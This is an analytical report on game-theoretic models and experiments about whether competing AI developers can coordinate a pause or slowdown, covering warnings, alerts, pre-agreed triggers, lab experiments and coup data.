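In these models, a company keeps to a slowdown because it would lose later if it cheated. *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* objects that this threat may fail in the race to superintelligence. If the first developer to reach some level of capability can make its rivals give up for good, it need not fear retaliation. The essay argues that nuclear deterrence worked differently because nobody could win secretly, whereas AI research can look like ordinary development or safety work until it passes the decisive level.

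The author states the objection in terms of the folk theorem, the result that patient players can sustain cooperation in a game repeated without end. According to the essay, the theorem requires a positive probability that the game goes on forever, but that requirement is too strict. If a game has a 1 percent chance of ending after each round, it will certainly end at some point, but players can still cooperate until then because the risk only makes them discount the future slightly more. The author's more important point is that a player chooses to end this game and profits by doing so.

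In the economic model of *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman, 2017), competing firms can go bankrupt and leave the market permanently. Under some conditions, including that no new firms can enter, patient firms start a price war immediately and fight until at most one is left. Patience usually helps cooperation, but here it makes fighting more attractive because the survivor has the market to itself for a long time. Wiseman also finds that the possibility of new entrants or impatience may help firms cooperate.

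In Fudenberg and Koh's model, patience favours pacing because the race destroys the future for everyone. A commenter on the essay made the same point, arguing that if uncontrolled AI systems are the real winners, a developer that cheats loses along with everyone else and has no reason to hurry. The author answered that the danger makes the prize uncertain but doesn't help anyone verify a pause, and that the developers most likely to cheat would be the most reckless.

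A permanent winner does not by itself rule out a pause. In the model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), somebody wins in the end even under a moratorium. Winning is worth 1 and losing 1 − W. A player that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, but if it wins, its technology is safe only with probability s. Otherwise it suffers a catastrophe worth −C. If P is its chance of winning when both behave alike, it prefers to keep to the moratorium when

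C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1

Suppose that losing is worth nothing (W = 1), that a player that races alone triples its odds of winning, and that a player that wins by racing faces a 10 percent risk of catastrophe. Two evenly matched players keep to the moratorium if a catastrophe is at least 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. If one player has an 80 percent chance of winning, its threshold falls to 0.33, but the other's rises to 4.3 because the laggard has more to gain from racing. If the players are evenly matched but think a rival's victory would be as bad as their own would be good (W = 2), the threshold is 5.7, so fear of a rival can undo much of the restraint that fear of the technology creates.

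The essay instead bases its conclusion on choosing the action with the smallest worst-case regret. The worst regret from pausing is that a rival cheats and wins. The essay assumes that the worst regret from cheating is a limited penalty for getting caught, such as sanctions. But cheating may also cause a catastrophe, and counting that regret can reverse the comparison.

The reply has limits, though. If permanent victory were worth ten times as much as pacing forever, a firm that cared only about its own profits would attempt a secret dash if its chance of success were above 10 percent.

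Whether a dash can succeed depends partly on the deployment lag. If a rival paces at half speed and notices cheating after six months, the cheater gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress. If a decisive lead is a year of such progress, a company starting level would have to cheat undetected for two years. The objection is therefore strongest if monitoring is slow or one company is already far ahead. It would also be stronger if AI that speeds up its own development made a short lead decisive, a possibility that none of these models includes.

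### As the estimated danger rises

The analysis below applies Fudenberg and Koh's model, by inference, to firms that revise their estimate of the hazard as evidence arrives. It uses the same α, β, r and g as before and assumes the hazard is constant above the threshold.

Suppose two firms start level with safety and both estimate the hazard at 0.3. Each would rather race whatever the other does, so both race, and no agreement could hold them back. Neither wants a joint slowdown either. New evidence then raises the estimate to 0.6. Both would now like to pace together, but whether they do depends on what each expects the other to do. Once the estimate passes 1, an endless race is no longer an equilibrium between firms that see each other's progress immediately.

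Meanwhile the firms have been moving away from safety. The last column of the table shows how long they can have raced beyond the threshold and still prefer waiting for safety to racing on:

| Estimated hazard | What can last at the threshold | Longest race after which both would still wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Only racing | None |
| 0.6 | Racing or pacing | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | Racing or pacing | 0.12 |
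| 1.2 | Only pacing | 0.19 |
| 2 | Only pacing | 0.28 |
| 4.7 | Only pacing | 0.34 |
| 10 | Only pacing | 0.30 |

If the estimate reaches 0.9 after 0.1 units of time, the firms can still pause and then pace. If it takes 0.2 units to reach 0.9, they are too far ahead and would wait only if the estimate were about 1.3 or more. After about 0.34 units, or about four months if one unit is a year, no estimate is high enough. The limit even falls at very high hazards, because firms that expect to be ruined before safety catches up see little point in waiting.

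Private evidence about the hazard would probably delay a slowdown further. A firm that put the hazard at 0.55 would know that its rival might put it at 0.45 and so not want any agreement. If Chassang's result carries over, firms would start pacing together only at a hazard some way above 0.5, and the more a firm stood to lose by pacing alone, the larger that margin would be.

It also matters which firm learns first. A leader that slows alone reduces the danger, at least until the follower catches up, but a follower that slows alone doesn't, because the leader's technology sets the hazard. Fortunately, the company with the most advanced models is also likely to have the earliest and clearest evidence of acceleration. But its slowdown only gives the follower time to become convinced as well. If the follower still believes the hazard is 0.3 when it catches up, it will overtake the former leader,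 which will then have no reason to keep waiting.

A pause could still be worth imposing on firms that no longer want one. Suppose the firms have raced for 0.3 units of time when they learn that the hazard is 1.2. They would choose to keep racing, which makes eventual disaster certain. If somebody made them pause until safety caught up and then pace, they would have about a 70 percent chance of never having a disaster.

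## How the timing and credibility of public warnings affect coordination

When developers learn about a danger separately, the last one to be convinced can delay a slowdown. A lab with early evidence could shorten the delay by publishing it, as could an outside evaluator. Whether a warning helps depends on when it comes and what rivals infer from it.

### Warnings that look like tactics

*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, describes two competing labs that each have a private early warning system. Each lab decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The paper finds a "hysteresis trap", in which both labs set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their position in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to start joint action.

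Some invented numbers show how such a trap can hold. Suppose the safety project costs a lab 1 and saves it 10 if the danger is real, and a lab that undertakes it alone also loses 3 to its rival. If both labs act, each can expect to gain if the danger is more than 10 percent likely. A lab that acts alone can expect to gain only if the danger is more than 40 percent likely. If each lab has decided to act only above 40 percent and expects the other to do the same, neither will act on a warning that puts the danger at 30 percent, even if both receive it.

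Sharing the warning may not help, because each lab would gain 3 if it could frighten the other into acting alone. The paper's other main result is that a lab can undermine trust in shared evidence by selectively disclosing results to make a warning look more severe. Suppose a test sounds an alarm 80 percent of the time if there is danger and 20 percent of the time if there isn't, and the chance of danger before testing is 20 percent. An alarm from a single, honestly reported test raises that chance to 50 percent. If the rival suspects that the lab ran five such tests and would have published any alarm it got, the same alarm raises it only to 27 percent. If the rival learned that the other four tests had found nothing, it would put the chance of danger below 1 percent.

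According to the paper, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence for themselves. In the example, a suspicious rival that ran one fresh test and got an alarm would go from 27 to 60 percent. A lab could also earn trust by committing beforehand to publish every result, though its rivals would need some way to check that it did so.

### When a true warning speeds up a rival

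A public warning can backfire even when everyone believes it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and began helping defenders fix them. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". A rival could also take the announcement as evidence that Anthropic was ahead. Ding (2026) sets out to model this problem in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

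One lab may have verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, and it knows how advanced its own research is. If it publishes a warning, defenders take precautions, and a rival decides whether to keep to its planned pace or accelerate. In Ding's numerical example, the rival gains 10 from accelerating if the first lab is advanced and nothing otherwise. Either way, it loses 3 by accelerating, plus another 3 from added risk once it knows the hazard is real. After a warning, it therefore accelerates only if it thinks the first lab is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced. Without any news, it would lose 1.4 on average by accelerating.

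Advanced labs produce 70 percent of dangerous findings, so if labs had to publish all of them, the rival would accelerate after every one. But labs can stay silent, and an advanced lab has more reason to, because it loses 3 if its rival accelerates, while a less advanced lab loses only 1. When a warning brings the lab a benefit of 4, before subtracting the effort of preparing it, 18 percent of advanced labs with a dangerous finding report it, compared with 28 percent of the others. Because advanced labs report less often, the rival's estimate of the chance that a warning came from an advanced lab falls to exactly 60 percent, and the rival accelerates after 61 percent of warnings.

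Paying labs to report can increase the risk of an accident. If a subsidy raises the benefit from 4 to 7, more labs report, but the rival accelerates every time, so warnings increase the risk, whereas at 4 they reduced it slightly. Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in Ding's model, because a lab that shares the harm from any accident would not pay to issue a warning that did more harm than good.

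No one in the model has to commit to anything, because the evidence is verifiable. Labs issue warnings in only one equilibrium. When the benefit of reporting is 1 or less, there is also an equilibrium in which all labs stay silent, because any lab that issued a warning would look advanced.

In the case with a benefit of 4, adding a confidential channel to defenders cuts the rival's response to public warnings from 61 to 8 percent and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, even if the channel provides only two thirds of the protection of a public warning. But rivals can't treat a warning as a cue to slow down together if they never hear of it, a drawback of secrecy that the model leaves out. The rival in Ding's model also cannot go slower than planned, so the model does not show when a warning would start a joint slowdown.

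It is also hard to tell how often companies respond this way. Ding notes that the public record does not show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's schedule. In another case, OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

Publishing capability findings, and not only warnings, might remove the incentive to race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that if every lab published its findings at once, labs would slow to the pace they would choose together, since none could get ahead. In the paper's illustrative calibration, the period of rapid takeoff lasts 18 months when three labs race and 69 months under a common rule. One lab's restraint does not slow the race in that model, which suggests that one lab's openness might not either.

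*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a "warning shot", a limited disaster that everyone sees, may not slow the race. If the winner takes nearly everything, learning that the technology is more dangerous hardly reduces the pressure to deploy first. According to the paper, a warning shot would work only if it led to new rules, such as liability for harm, that changed what the players stood to gain.

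### An alert that holds a slowdown together

Economists who design public information often assume that players will settle on the most harmful behaviour consistent with what they know. Basak and Zhou (2025), in *Panics and Early Warnings*, found a way to prevent panics such as bank runs under that assumption. By inference, the same method could protect a slowdown that has already begun, where labs might return to the race much as depositors withdraw their money in a bank run.

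Their simplest example has two players. Suppose two labs have slowed down, and the slowdown is doomed, fragile or robust. A doomed slowdown collapses whatever the labs do, a fragile one collapses if either lab leaves, and a robust one survives even if both leave. A lab that leaves immediately gets 1. A lab that leaves later gets 1 if the slowdown survives and 1 − c if it collapses, where c is a small penalty for delay. A lab that stays gets 2 if the slowdown survives and 0 if it collapses.

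Announcing at the start that the slowdown isn't doomed may not keep the labs in it. If the slowdown is probably fragile, each lab may still leave because it expects the other to. Basak and Zhou's evaluator instead promises to issue an alert on a later date if, and only if, collapse has become inevitable by then, including when a lab's departure has made it inevitable.

A lab that planned to leave whatever happened would leave at once to avoid the cost of delay. So a lab that has waited will stay unless there is an alert, and the other lab can rely on this. Even a lab that fears its rival will leave immediately does better by waiting if the delay cost, c, is less than g/(1 − g), where g is the probability that the slowdown is robust. If g is 10 percent, each lab will accept a delay cost of up to 0.11. Both labs then wait, and the slowdown collapses only if it is doomed. This is the only behaviour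 consistent with both labs being rational and expecting each other to be rational.

With many players and independent private signals, a prompt alert removes most but not all of the panic. In an example with the same payoffs, except that a player that leaves after the collapse gets 0, the slowdown has a 10 percent chance of becoming vulnerable before the alert is due. Without an alert, it collapses unless it could survive losing half of its members. Basak and Zhou's formula implies that the alert lowers this threshold to about 9 percent.

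An evaluator that cares only about preventing collapse doesn't need to commit in advance, because it has nothing to gain from misreporting when the date arrives. If it also wanted to postpone an inevitable collapse, it would be tempted to stay quiet, and the labs would know this.

The alert must come soon enough that labs lose little by waiting, and the evaluator must schedule another one each time the labs receive new private evidence. This is a problem because AI developers receive such evidence constantly. They can also change course, but the alert works only if departures are irreversible. A lab that could return if it saw no alert might leave at once, and its departure could itself trigger the alert.

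Basak and Zhou point out that their alert cannot persuade players to take an irreversible action such as investing. Such an alert might therefore stop labs from leaving a slowdown, but would not persuade them to begin one they couldn't reverse.

*Diffusing Coordination Risk* (Basak and Zhou, 2020) proposes frequent public tests of whether the regime has survived so far, in a setting where players decide in a fixed order. If the tests are frequent enough, there is a single equilibrium in cutoff strategies, in which nobody attacks a regime that has passed the latest test. Few players move between any two tests, so each group can do little damage by itself. The last group has no later attacks to fear, so its members don't attack. The group before it can expect this and doesn't attack either, and the same reasoning extends back to the first group.

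A slowdown could copy this by staggering its members' renewal dates and confirming publicly after each date that the slowdown still holds. With four labs, however, each date would involve at least a quarter of the members, which may be too many.

The same result applies when organisers are trying to start a slowdown, because the regime at that stage is the race itself. If a public announcement followed every lab's decision and confirmed that the race was still on, this would discourage the next lab from slowing. Organisers should therefore report how many labs have joined, as in Dasgupta's model, where this information can persuade doubtful players to join.

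### Evidence held in reserve

By inference, the policy in *Informational Puts* could start a slowdown as well as preserve one. Its designer sets a target for how participation should grow and stays silent while players meet it. If they fall behind, the designer releases public evidence that will probably make them slightly more willing to take part but has a small chance of making them much less willing.

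Suppose developers think it 40 percent likely that the danger is so great that slowing is best whatever others do. If too few slow, the designer runs a test that will raise this estimate to 41 percent with probability 10/11 or lower it to 30 percent with probability 1/11. If too few still slow, the designer runs more tests. A series of small increases can raise the estimate until each developer would slow even alone. Developers can foresee this, so they expect others to slow and do so themselves from the start. The designer then never has to release the evidence. The policy resembles a put option, which insures an investor against a fall in price and may never be used.

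The outcome the designer wants is the only equilibrium unless developers start out so pessimistic that they would race even if they expected everyone else to slow. The designer doesn't need to commit to future releases in advance. Even a discouraging result leaves enough doubt for the policy to keep working, so releasing the evidence is still in the designer's interest when the time comes. The policy can also work with statements alone instead of tests, but then there is also an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the statements.

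If developers are too pessimistic, silence doesn't work. The designer should release precise evidence immediately, because participation falls during any delay and those who remain become harder to persuade.

The policy requires that players can change course only occasionally, because if they could all switch at once, the designer would have no time to respond. AI companies have some of this inertia, but there are too few of them for the result to give much assurance. The paper extends the result to a large, finite number of players, but halving the bound on the possible shortfall takes 512 times as many players.

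A real evaluator would also find it hard to keep evidence in reserve. An organisation like METR can't choose how likely each finding is, and if developers discovered that it was holding back alarming results for strategic reasons, they might stop trusting the results it published.

### When both sides try to persuade

In the models so far, a single designer controls the public information. In *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025) instead have a regime and an opposition leader compete for influence. Both know how strong the regime is, and both can spend resources to shift the private signals from which citizens judge its strength. Neither can commit to a message in advance. Citizens take their signals at face value, and the partisans among them attack the regime regardless of what they hear.

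If neither side communicates, the game has a single equilibrium. When the cost of attacking is half the gain from success, the regime falls if its strength is below 0.5. If a fifth of citizens are partisans, that threshold rises to 0.6. In the AI case, if a fifth of developers were known to slow down regardless of what the others did, a slowdown could succeed even if it needed up to 60 percent of developers to take part.

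When communication is possible, neither side spends anything on it if the regime is very strong or very weak. In the equilibrium that Lukyanov and Makhmudova describe, when the regime is on the brink of collapse, the opposition campaigns but the regime stays silent because it gains almost nothing by surviving. So if defenders of the AI race went quiet, that would not necessarily mean they felt secure.

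Rival labs are unlikely to take each other's claims at face value. Suppose there are no partisans, the signals have a variance of 1, and a campaign makes a slowdown appear to need 20 percentage points fewer participants than it does. Developers that believed the campaign would complete slowdowns that needed up to 56 percent of developers to take part, rather than 50 percent, but developers that saw through it would not change their behaviour. The public and politicians may be easier to persuade than rivals, which is one reason a warning can change the political debate before it changes what any lab does.

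### Triggers agreed in advance

Developers could avoid some of these problems by agreeing beforehand what evidence would make them stop. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a scheme of this kind, based on tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and the other developers are notified and pause related work. They then analyse the danger, put precautions in place and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds. The proposal has four versions:

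- Developers pause voluntarily, under public pressure.
- Developers agree collectively to pause under certain conditions.
- One auditor tests the models of several developers, all of which agree to pause if any model fails.
- The law requires developers to run the tests and to pause if they find dangerous capabilities.

The proposal identified antitrust law as a major obstacle because it restricts agreements among competitors. In 2026, Anthropic weakened the voluntary version by dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally, and the US Treasury Secretary made the legal version seem unlikely by saying the country could not pause. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing support for a slowdown, but noted that roughly 40 percent of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI.

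Pachocki's November proposal for common limits kept the idea of a shared trigger. His limits depend mainly on how capable models are, whereas the 2023 scheme takes effect only when a test finds something dangerous. The outside auditors that six companies agreed to hire in December could run such tests, but that agreement does not commit any of the companies to pause if another company's model fails.

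If developers agree on a trigger in advance, they know which piece of news they will act on and have a common date for acting. A shared auditor could also make the warning credible without showing rivals how the model works. Ding's problem would remain, since a failed test suggests the lab is advanced, but rivals that kept the agreement could not use the news to catch up.

One big announcement may also have an advantage. Morris and Yildiz (2019), in *Crises*, show that a large common shock can make most players switch under conditions in which they otherwise would not. This requires extreme changes to be fairly common, so that a large shock makes players less sure how their payoffs compare with others'. A series of small warnings might never have this effect. But an evaluator that saved its evidence for one announcement would delay the warning.

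### Late alarms and false reassurance

If developers agree to act when an alarm sounds, they may also take its absence as a sign of safety. A variation on the earlier example of a closing window shows the harm this can do. The costs and the 20 percent chance of danger stay the same, but the two developers now have a test that detects a real danger 60 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm. If no alarm sounds, the probability of danger falls to 9 percent. The table shows how sure each developer must be that the other will slow.

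| Chance that the window closes before the next signal, if there is danger | No test | After an alarm | After no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 18% | Not worth slowing even together |
| 25% | 33% | 8% | 61% |

Suppose each developer thinks the other is 50 percent likely to slow. In the first row, neither would slow without a test, so a test that leads both to slow in 60 percent of dangerous cases is a clear improvement. In the second row, both would slow without a test. The test spares them a needless slowdown when there is no danger, but it also leads them to keep racing in the 40 percent of dangerous cases it misses. If they wrongly believed that it caught 90 percent of dangers, the absence of a warning would lower their estimate of the probability of danger to about 2 percent and make them even less willing to slow.

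Waiting for the test result makes a timely alarm less likely. If the test takes until the next signal to complete and there is a 25 percent chance that the window closes first, a real danger triggers an alarm in time in only 45 percent of cases. Basak and Zhou's disaster alert would work even less well as an alarm about AI, because it comes only once disaster is inevitable. Depositors can still withdraw their money from a failing bank at that point, but a developer may have no equivalent way to escape.

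Developers could instead agree to slow down on a fixed date unless tests had shown by then that continuing was safe. *Coordinated Pausing* applies this rule to resuming work after a pause. Using it to start a slowdown would keep the shared date and stop developers from treating a missing or late result as permission to continue. It would also make them slow down in many cases where there was no danger. In the example, the rule is still worthwhile if the window has a more than 5 percent chance of closing before the next signal and the developers trust each other to keep to the date.

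## What experiments and field data show

Economists have tested parts of this theory by paying people to play the games, and Baker and colleagues fitted the one-shot version to the history of coups. None of these studies combines private signals, repeated attempts and a growing danger.

### Failed attempts and new information

In the repeated game of Angeletos and colleagues, players who have seen an attack fail are less willing to attack again, and a new attack requires new information. Olga Shurchkov tested both predictions in the laboratory, beginning with her doctoral thesis (Shurchkov (2008), *Essays in macroeconomics and experiments*). The published version, Shurchkov (2012), *Coordination and learning in dynamic global games*, uses a two-stage game in which subjects with different private information decide whether to attack a status quo and can attack again if it survives.

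As predicted, subjects attacked less readily after a failure, and more readily when new and more precise information followed it. The thesis also reports that attacks were smaller when the status quo was stronger or attacking cost more, as the theory predicts. These laboratory results support the claims that a quiet phase follows a failed slowdown and that better evidence can end it. The experiment had only two stages, so it can't show how long such a phase lasts or whether attempts can recur indefinitely.

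However, subjects attacked more in the first stage than the theory predicts. Shurchkov traced this not to a taste for attacking but to subjects' beliefs that more of the others would attack than the equilibrium implies.

In the running example of the repeated game, developers slow at the first date if their signal is at or below −0.57. Suppose they overestimate one another and slow at any signal up to 0. The race then slows for θ up to 0.36 instead of 0.22, which is a gain. But if the attempt fails and everyone knows the cutoff was 0, the floor also rises to 0.36, and under equation (5) another attempt is possible only once β reaches about 280 instead of 48.

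A later experiment is relevant to the claim that expectations alone can decide the outcome. In *Public announcements and coordination in dynamic global games*, Shurchkov (2016) added an announcement by an outsider who knew nothing about the state of the world. When the theory allowed several equilibria, the announcement significantly changed the probability of a successful attack. An announcement that carries no information about the state should have this effect only if players use it to guess what others will do. This suggests that a proposed date for a slowdown could matter even if whoever proposed it had no special knowledge of the labs' evidence.

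### Choosing when to move

Brindisi, Çelen and Hyndman (2014), in *The effect of endogenous timing on coordination under asymmetric information*, studied a global game in which two players each choose when to invest. In equilibrium, a confident player invests at once, which may lead a partner to invest who would otherwise have stayed out. The partner learns from the early investment that the first player's evidence was favorable, and no longer has any doubt about what that player will do.

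The abstract of an earlier version, *The Effect of Endogenous Timing on Coordination Under Asymmetric Information* (Brindisi and Hyndman, 2011), reports that the first effect influenced subjects more than the second, and that subjects' payoffs improved significantly when they could choose their timing. This supports Dasgupta's result that a second chance can help and fits Qi's finding that the benefit of delay comes from learning. If labs behave the same way, the first lab to slow down would persuade its rivals mainly through what its decision implied about its evidence. Rivals that attributed the decision to a chip shortage or a publicity campaign would learn much less from it.

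In *An experiment of social learning with endogenous timing*, subjects also delayed when waiting let them watch the other player. They were choosing between a safe, reversible option and a risky, irreversible one.

### Which action players can take back

*Coordination via delay* (Jin, Zhou and Brandenburger, 2023) reports the largest effect of a delay option. The subjects, students at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, played in groups of four. The safe action always paid 45 points. The risky action paid 55 if all four took it and 5 otherwise. To expect at least as much from the risky action, a player had to be at least 80 percent sure that the other three would all take it, or about 93 percent sure of each one if their choices were independent.

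In the version with delay, a player could commit to the safe action at once or wait. Those who waited learned whether anyone had committed and then chose between the two actions. Delay should help because a player who wanted the safe payoff could have taken it at once, so waiting signals an intention to take the risk if everyone else waits too. Jin and colleagues prove that waiting, then taking the risk if everyone else has waited, is the only behaviour that survives when inferior strategies are successively discarded, provided that players would not hurt others for no gain and believe the same of one another. Ordinary equilibrium analysis also allows everyone to wait and then play safe.

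Among groups that stayed together for 15 rounds (21 with the delay option and 21 without), 14 percent of outcomes were fully successful without the option and more than 60 percent with it. In every round, over 70 percent of subjects with the option followed the predicted strategy. In all, 396 students played in fixed groups, and another 224 played ten rounds with partners who changed each time. The changing groups succeeded only 0.6 percent of the time without the option, and their success rate was about 17 percentage points higher with it. Average earnings did not rise significantly, because more people took the risk in groups that then failed.

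The result also depended on which action was irreversible. Jin and colleagues compared several versions in which subjects could see how many others had made each choice, with 11 or 12 fixed groups in each:

| What players could do in the first period | Success rate compared with no first period | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No first period | – | 42.2 |
| Commit to the safe action, or wait | 43 points higher | 48.7 |
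| Announce either action without being bound | 24 points higher (not significant) | 46.4 |
| Commit to the risky action, or wait | 10 points higher (not significant) | 42.6 |

If slowing is the risky action, the last row is the closest to Dasgupta's model, in which early movers commit to taking part. It showed no reliable improvement, and its subjects earned less than the 45 points they could all have earned by playing safe. This is some, though indirect, evidence against relying on a few labs to lead. These players knew all the payoffs, faced no penalty for waiting, and failed if even one of them refused. Dasgupta's result depends on private signals, a penalty for delay, and a critical mass that can be far smaller than the whole group.

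Suppose each lab could sign a contract for several years of computing power that only made sense if it worked at full speed. A lab that visibly declined to sign would give its rivals some evidence that it was open to slowing. This restraint might be easier to obtain than a promise to slow, but only if rivals could see that the lab had not signed.

### A danger point that nobody can locate

Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran the best-known experiments on avoiding a catastrophe when the threshold is uncertain. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), students in groups of ten each proposed a target for the group, pledged an amount, and then contributed chips to a common pool. If the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost €15. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was equally likely to lie anywhere between 100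 and 200.

When the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other players have contributed 149, one more chip prevents the catastrophe, so no player wants to withhold it, and the game is one of coordination. When the threshold could be anywhere in the range, an extra chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player and €1.50 to all ten together. After the first few, each chip costs its buyer €1, so the uncertainty turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma in which every player prefers to leave the purchase to someone else.

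Behaviour followed the theory closely. Groups that knew the threshold usually avoided the catastrophe, even when they did not know how large the loss would be. Groups that did not know the threshold could still agree that a high target was desirable, but their cooperation collapsed. Their position resembles that of the executives who have endorsed a slowdown without naming a start date.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range. Cooperation improved abruptly at a certain width, from near-certain failure to frequent success. With the payoffs above, an extra €1 chip pays for itself only if the range is narrower than about 15 chips, so cutting it from 100 to 50 should achieve nothing.

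For AI, the threshold would be the point of no return, not the critical mass. The experiments weaken the basic global-game assumption that slowing is a coordination problem once developers take the danger seriously. Developers who agree that there is a point of no return, but have little idea where it lies, may each find that a bit more progress adds little to their own risk. Waiting for better evidence could make them much more willing to slow, but only if the evidence located the danger quite precisely. A long wait that merely halved the uncertainty might be wasted. The groups in the experiments could not wait for evidence, so the results show how far better knowledge would help, but not whether people would delay too long to get it.

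### An AI race with a known risk

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the experiment whose framing is closest to AI. Online participants played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. In every round they chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

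The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum risk at 10, 60 or 90 percent and analysed data from 338 participants.

They also worked out that if players can only be always Safe or always Unsafe, mutual Unsafe play is the sole equilibrium when the maximum risk is below about 51 percent. Between 51 and 92 percent, mutual Safe play is also an equilibrium, and above 92 percent it is the only one. Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing has the same three zones. The fourth column below, derived from the payoffs, shows how sure a player must be that its rival will always be Safe before it prefers to be Safe too.

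| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both are always Safe | Expected points each if both are always Unsafe | Confidence in the rival needed | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | No level is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 3% | 56% |

Players could also respond to each other, which changes the equilibria. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice wins the race at little risk, so always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium. At 10 and 60 percent, players in equilibrium start with Unsafe and stay with it. At 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival.

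By either analysis, raising the risk from 60 to 90 percent should have made people much more careful. It had no detectable effect, and this was the main comparison Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. At the highest risk, a winner who chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time had about an even chance of losing everything. Participants' general attitude to risk, measured with a separate gamble, did not predict their choices either. The lack of response to higher risk is the clearest evidence here against the hope that growing danger alone will stop a race. The drop in Unsafe choices from 64 to 56 percent is weaker evidence in the other direction, because the researchers added the 10 percent version later, with a different mix of nationalities, and the difference is not significant once they control for such factors.

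The rival's last move did predict behaviour. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen it, which would raise a 45 percent chance to about 66 percent. This fits a central assumption of the pacing models, that each side matches the other. But the result is exploratory. In the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect is less than half as large as in the comparable regression and just misses significance. Some pairs may simply have been more reckless throughout.

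The finding in the title is even more fragile. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so those behind took more risks. That estimate is barely significant (p = 0.048) and loses significance if the regression leaves out each participant's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect is reversed, with those ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. The experiment adds only a little to the case that lagging AI companies will cut corners, though it would be reasonable to expect that they will.

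The setback also hit only the winner, so a participant who fell behind was safe. At 90 percent, the equilibrium strategy works partly because it keeps a player half a step behind an Unsafe rival. Staying behind would not protect a player in a race towards a shared catastrophe.

### Coups as global games

The field evidence comes from Baker and colleagues, whose data on coups cover about 130 countries from 1950 to 2021. The data include 839 country-years with a coup attempt, and in 376 of those at least one attempt succeeded. The researchers estimated how much participants stood to gain, how strong the regime was, and how noisy the participants' information was. They needed the size of each attempt to measure the noise, but nobody had counted participants, so they treated coups recorded as conspiracies as small and those recorded as popular as large.

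All 198 small coup attempts failed, and 71 of the 82 large ones succeeded. A critical mass would produce this pattern, but many other theories would also predict it, and the labels are rough. In the simplest version of the model, the estimated noise is about as large as the variation in regime strength, close to the α = β = 1 of this report's first worked example. These estimates satisfy the condition for a unique equilibrium, but Baker and colleagues imposed that condition to estimate the model, so the data do not show that coups have only one equilibrium.

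The model reproduces the average frequency of coup attempts, about 8 percent of country-years, and their average success rate, about 45 percent. This is expected, because the researchers chose its parameters to fit those data. They did not test it on coups outside the data, so how well it would predict new ones is unknown. Contrary to expectation, the estimates also linked measures meant to protect governments from coups with weaker regimes, perhaps because governments in danger are more likely to adopt them.

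Their simulations separate how much people want a coup from how feasible it is. Making countries one standard deviation more democratic reduces coup attempts by about 7 percent, because participants have less to gain. Making information one standard deviation more reliable barely changes the number of successful coups. It mostly removes cases in which many people join a coup that fails, and there were only three of those to begin with. The fitted model implies these effects, but no one observed them. If slowdowns worked the same way, better private evidence would keep some labs from slowing down in vain, but it wouldn't make successful slowdowns much more common.

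The study does not address learning from failure, because it treats each country in each year as a separate game. It also assumes that an attempt occurs whenever participants would gain from success, however poor the odds. Researchers could use the same records to test whether a failed coup makes another less likely in the following years, which is the prediction that matters most for repeated slowdowns.

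### From students and plotters to AI companies

Experiments with stakes of a few pounds may not predict how a board would act when it could lose its company. Larger stakes should make people calculate more carefully, and boards have advisers to do it for them. According to Baker and colleagues, models of people who reason only a few steps ahead often explain laboratory behaviour better than global games do. More careful calculation would help with that weakness of the theory. It would do less to correct the error Shurchkov found in people's beliefs about others, because no adviser has data on how rival labs respond to a long slowdown.

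The experiments' groups of two to four players are about the right size to represent the leading AI companies, whereas the coup model assumes a very large number of participants. The companies also deal with the same few rivals year after year, so the fixed groups in Shanghai resemble them more than the changing ones do. But those fixed groups had 15 rounds to build trust, and a student who took the risk in a failed attempt earned only 40 points less than by playing safe, a difference worth less than half a US dollar. An AI company that slows for a year while its rivals race may not get another chance to coordinate.

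Companies also have different motives from students. The explanation for why waiting helped in the experiment by Jin and colleagues holds only if players would not hurt others when they gain nothing by it. When the researchers tested this in 160 subjects, about 90 percent both met the condition and expected others to. But firms competing for the same customers often gain from a rival's loss. A lab might wait, let the others commit to slowing, and then race, which the explanation rules out. The large improvement from delay is therefore the result least likely to carry over to AI labs.

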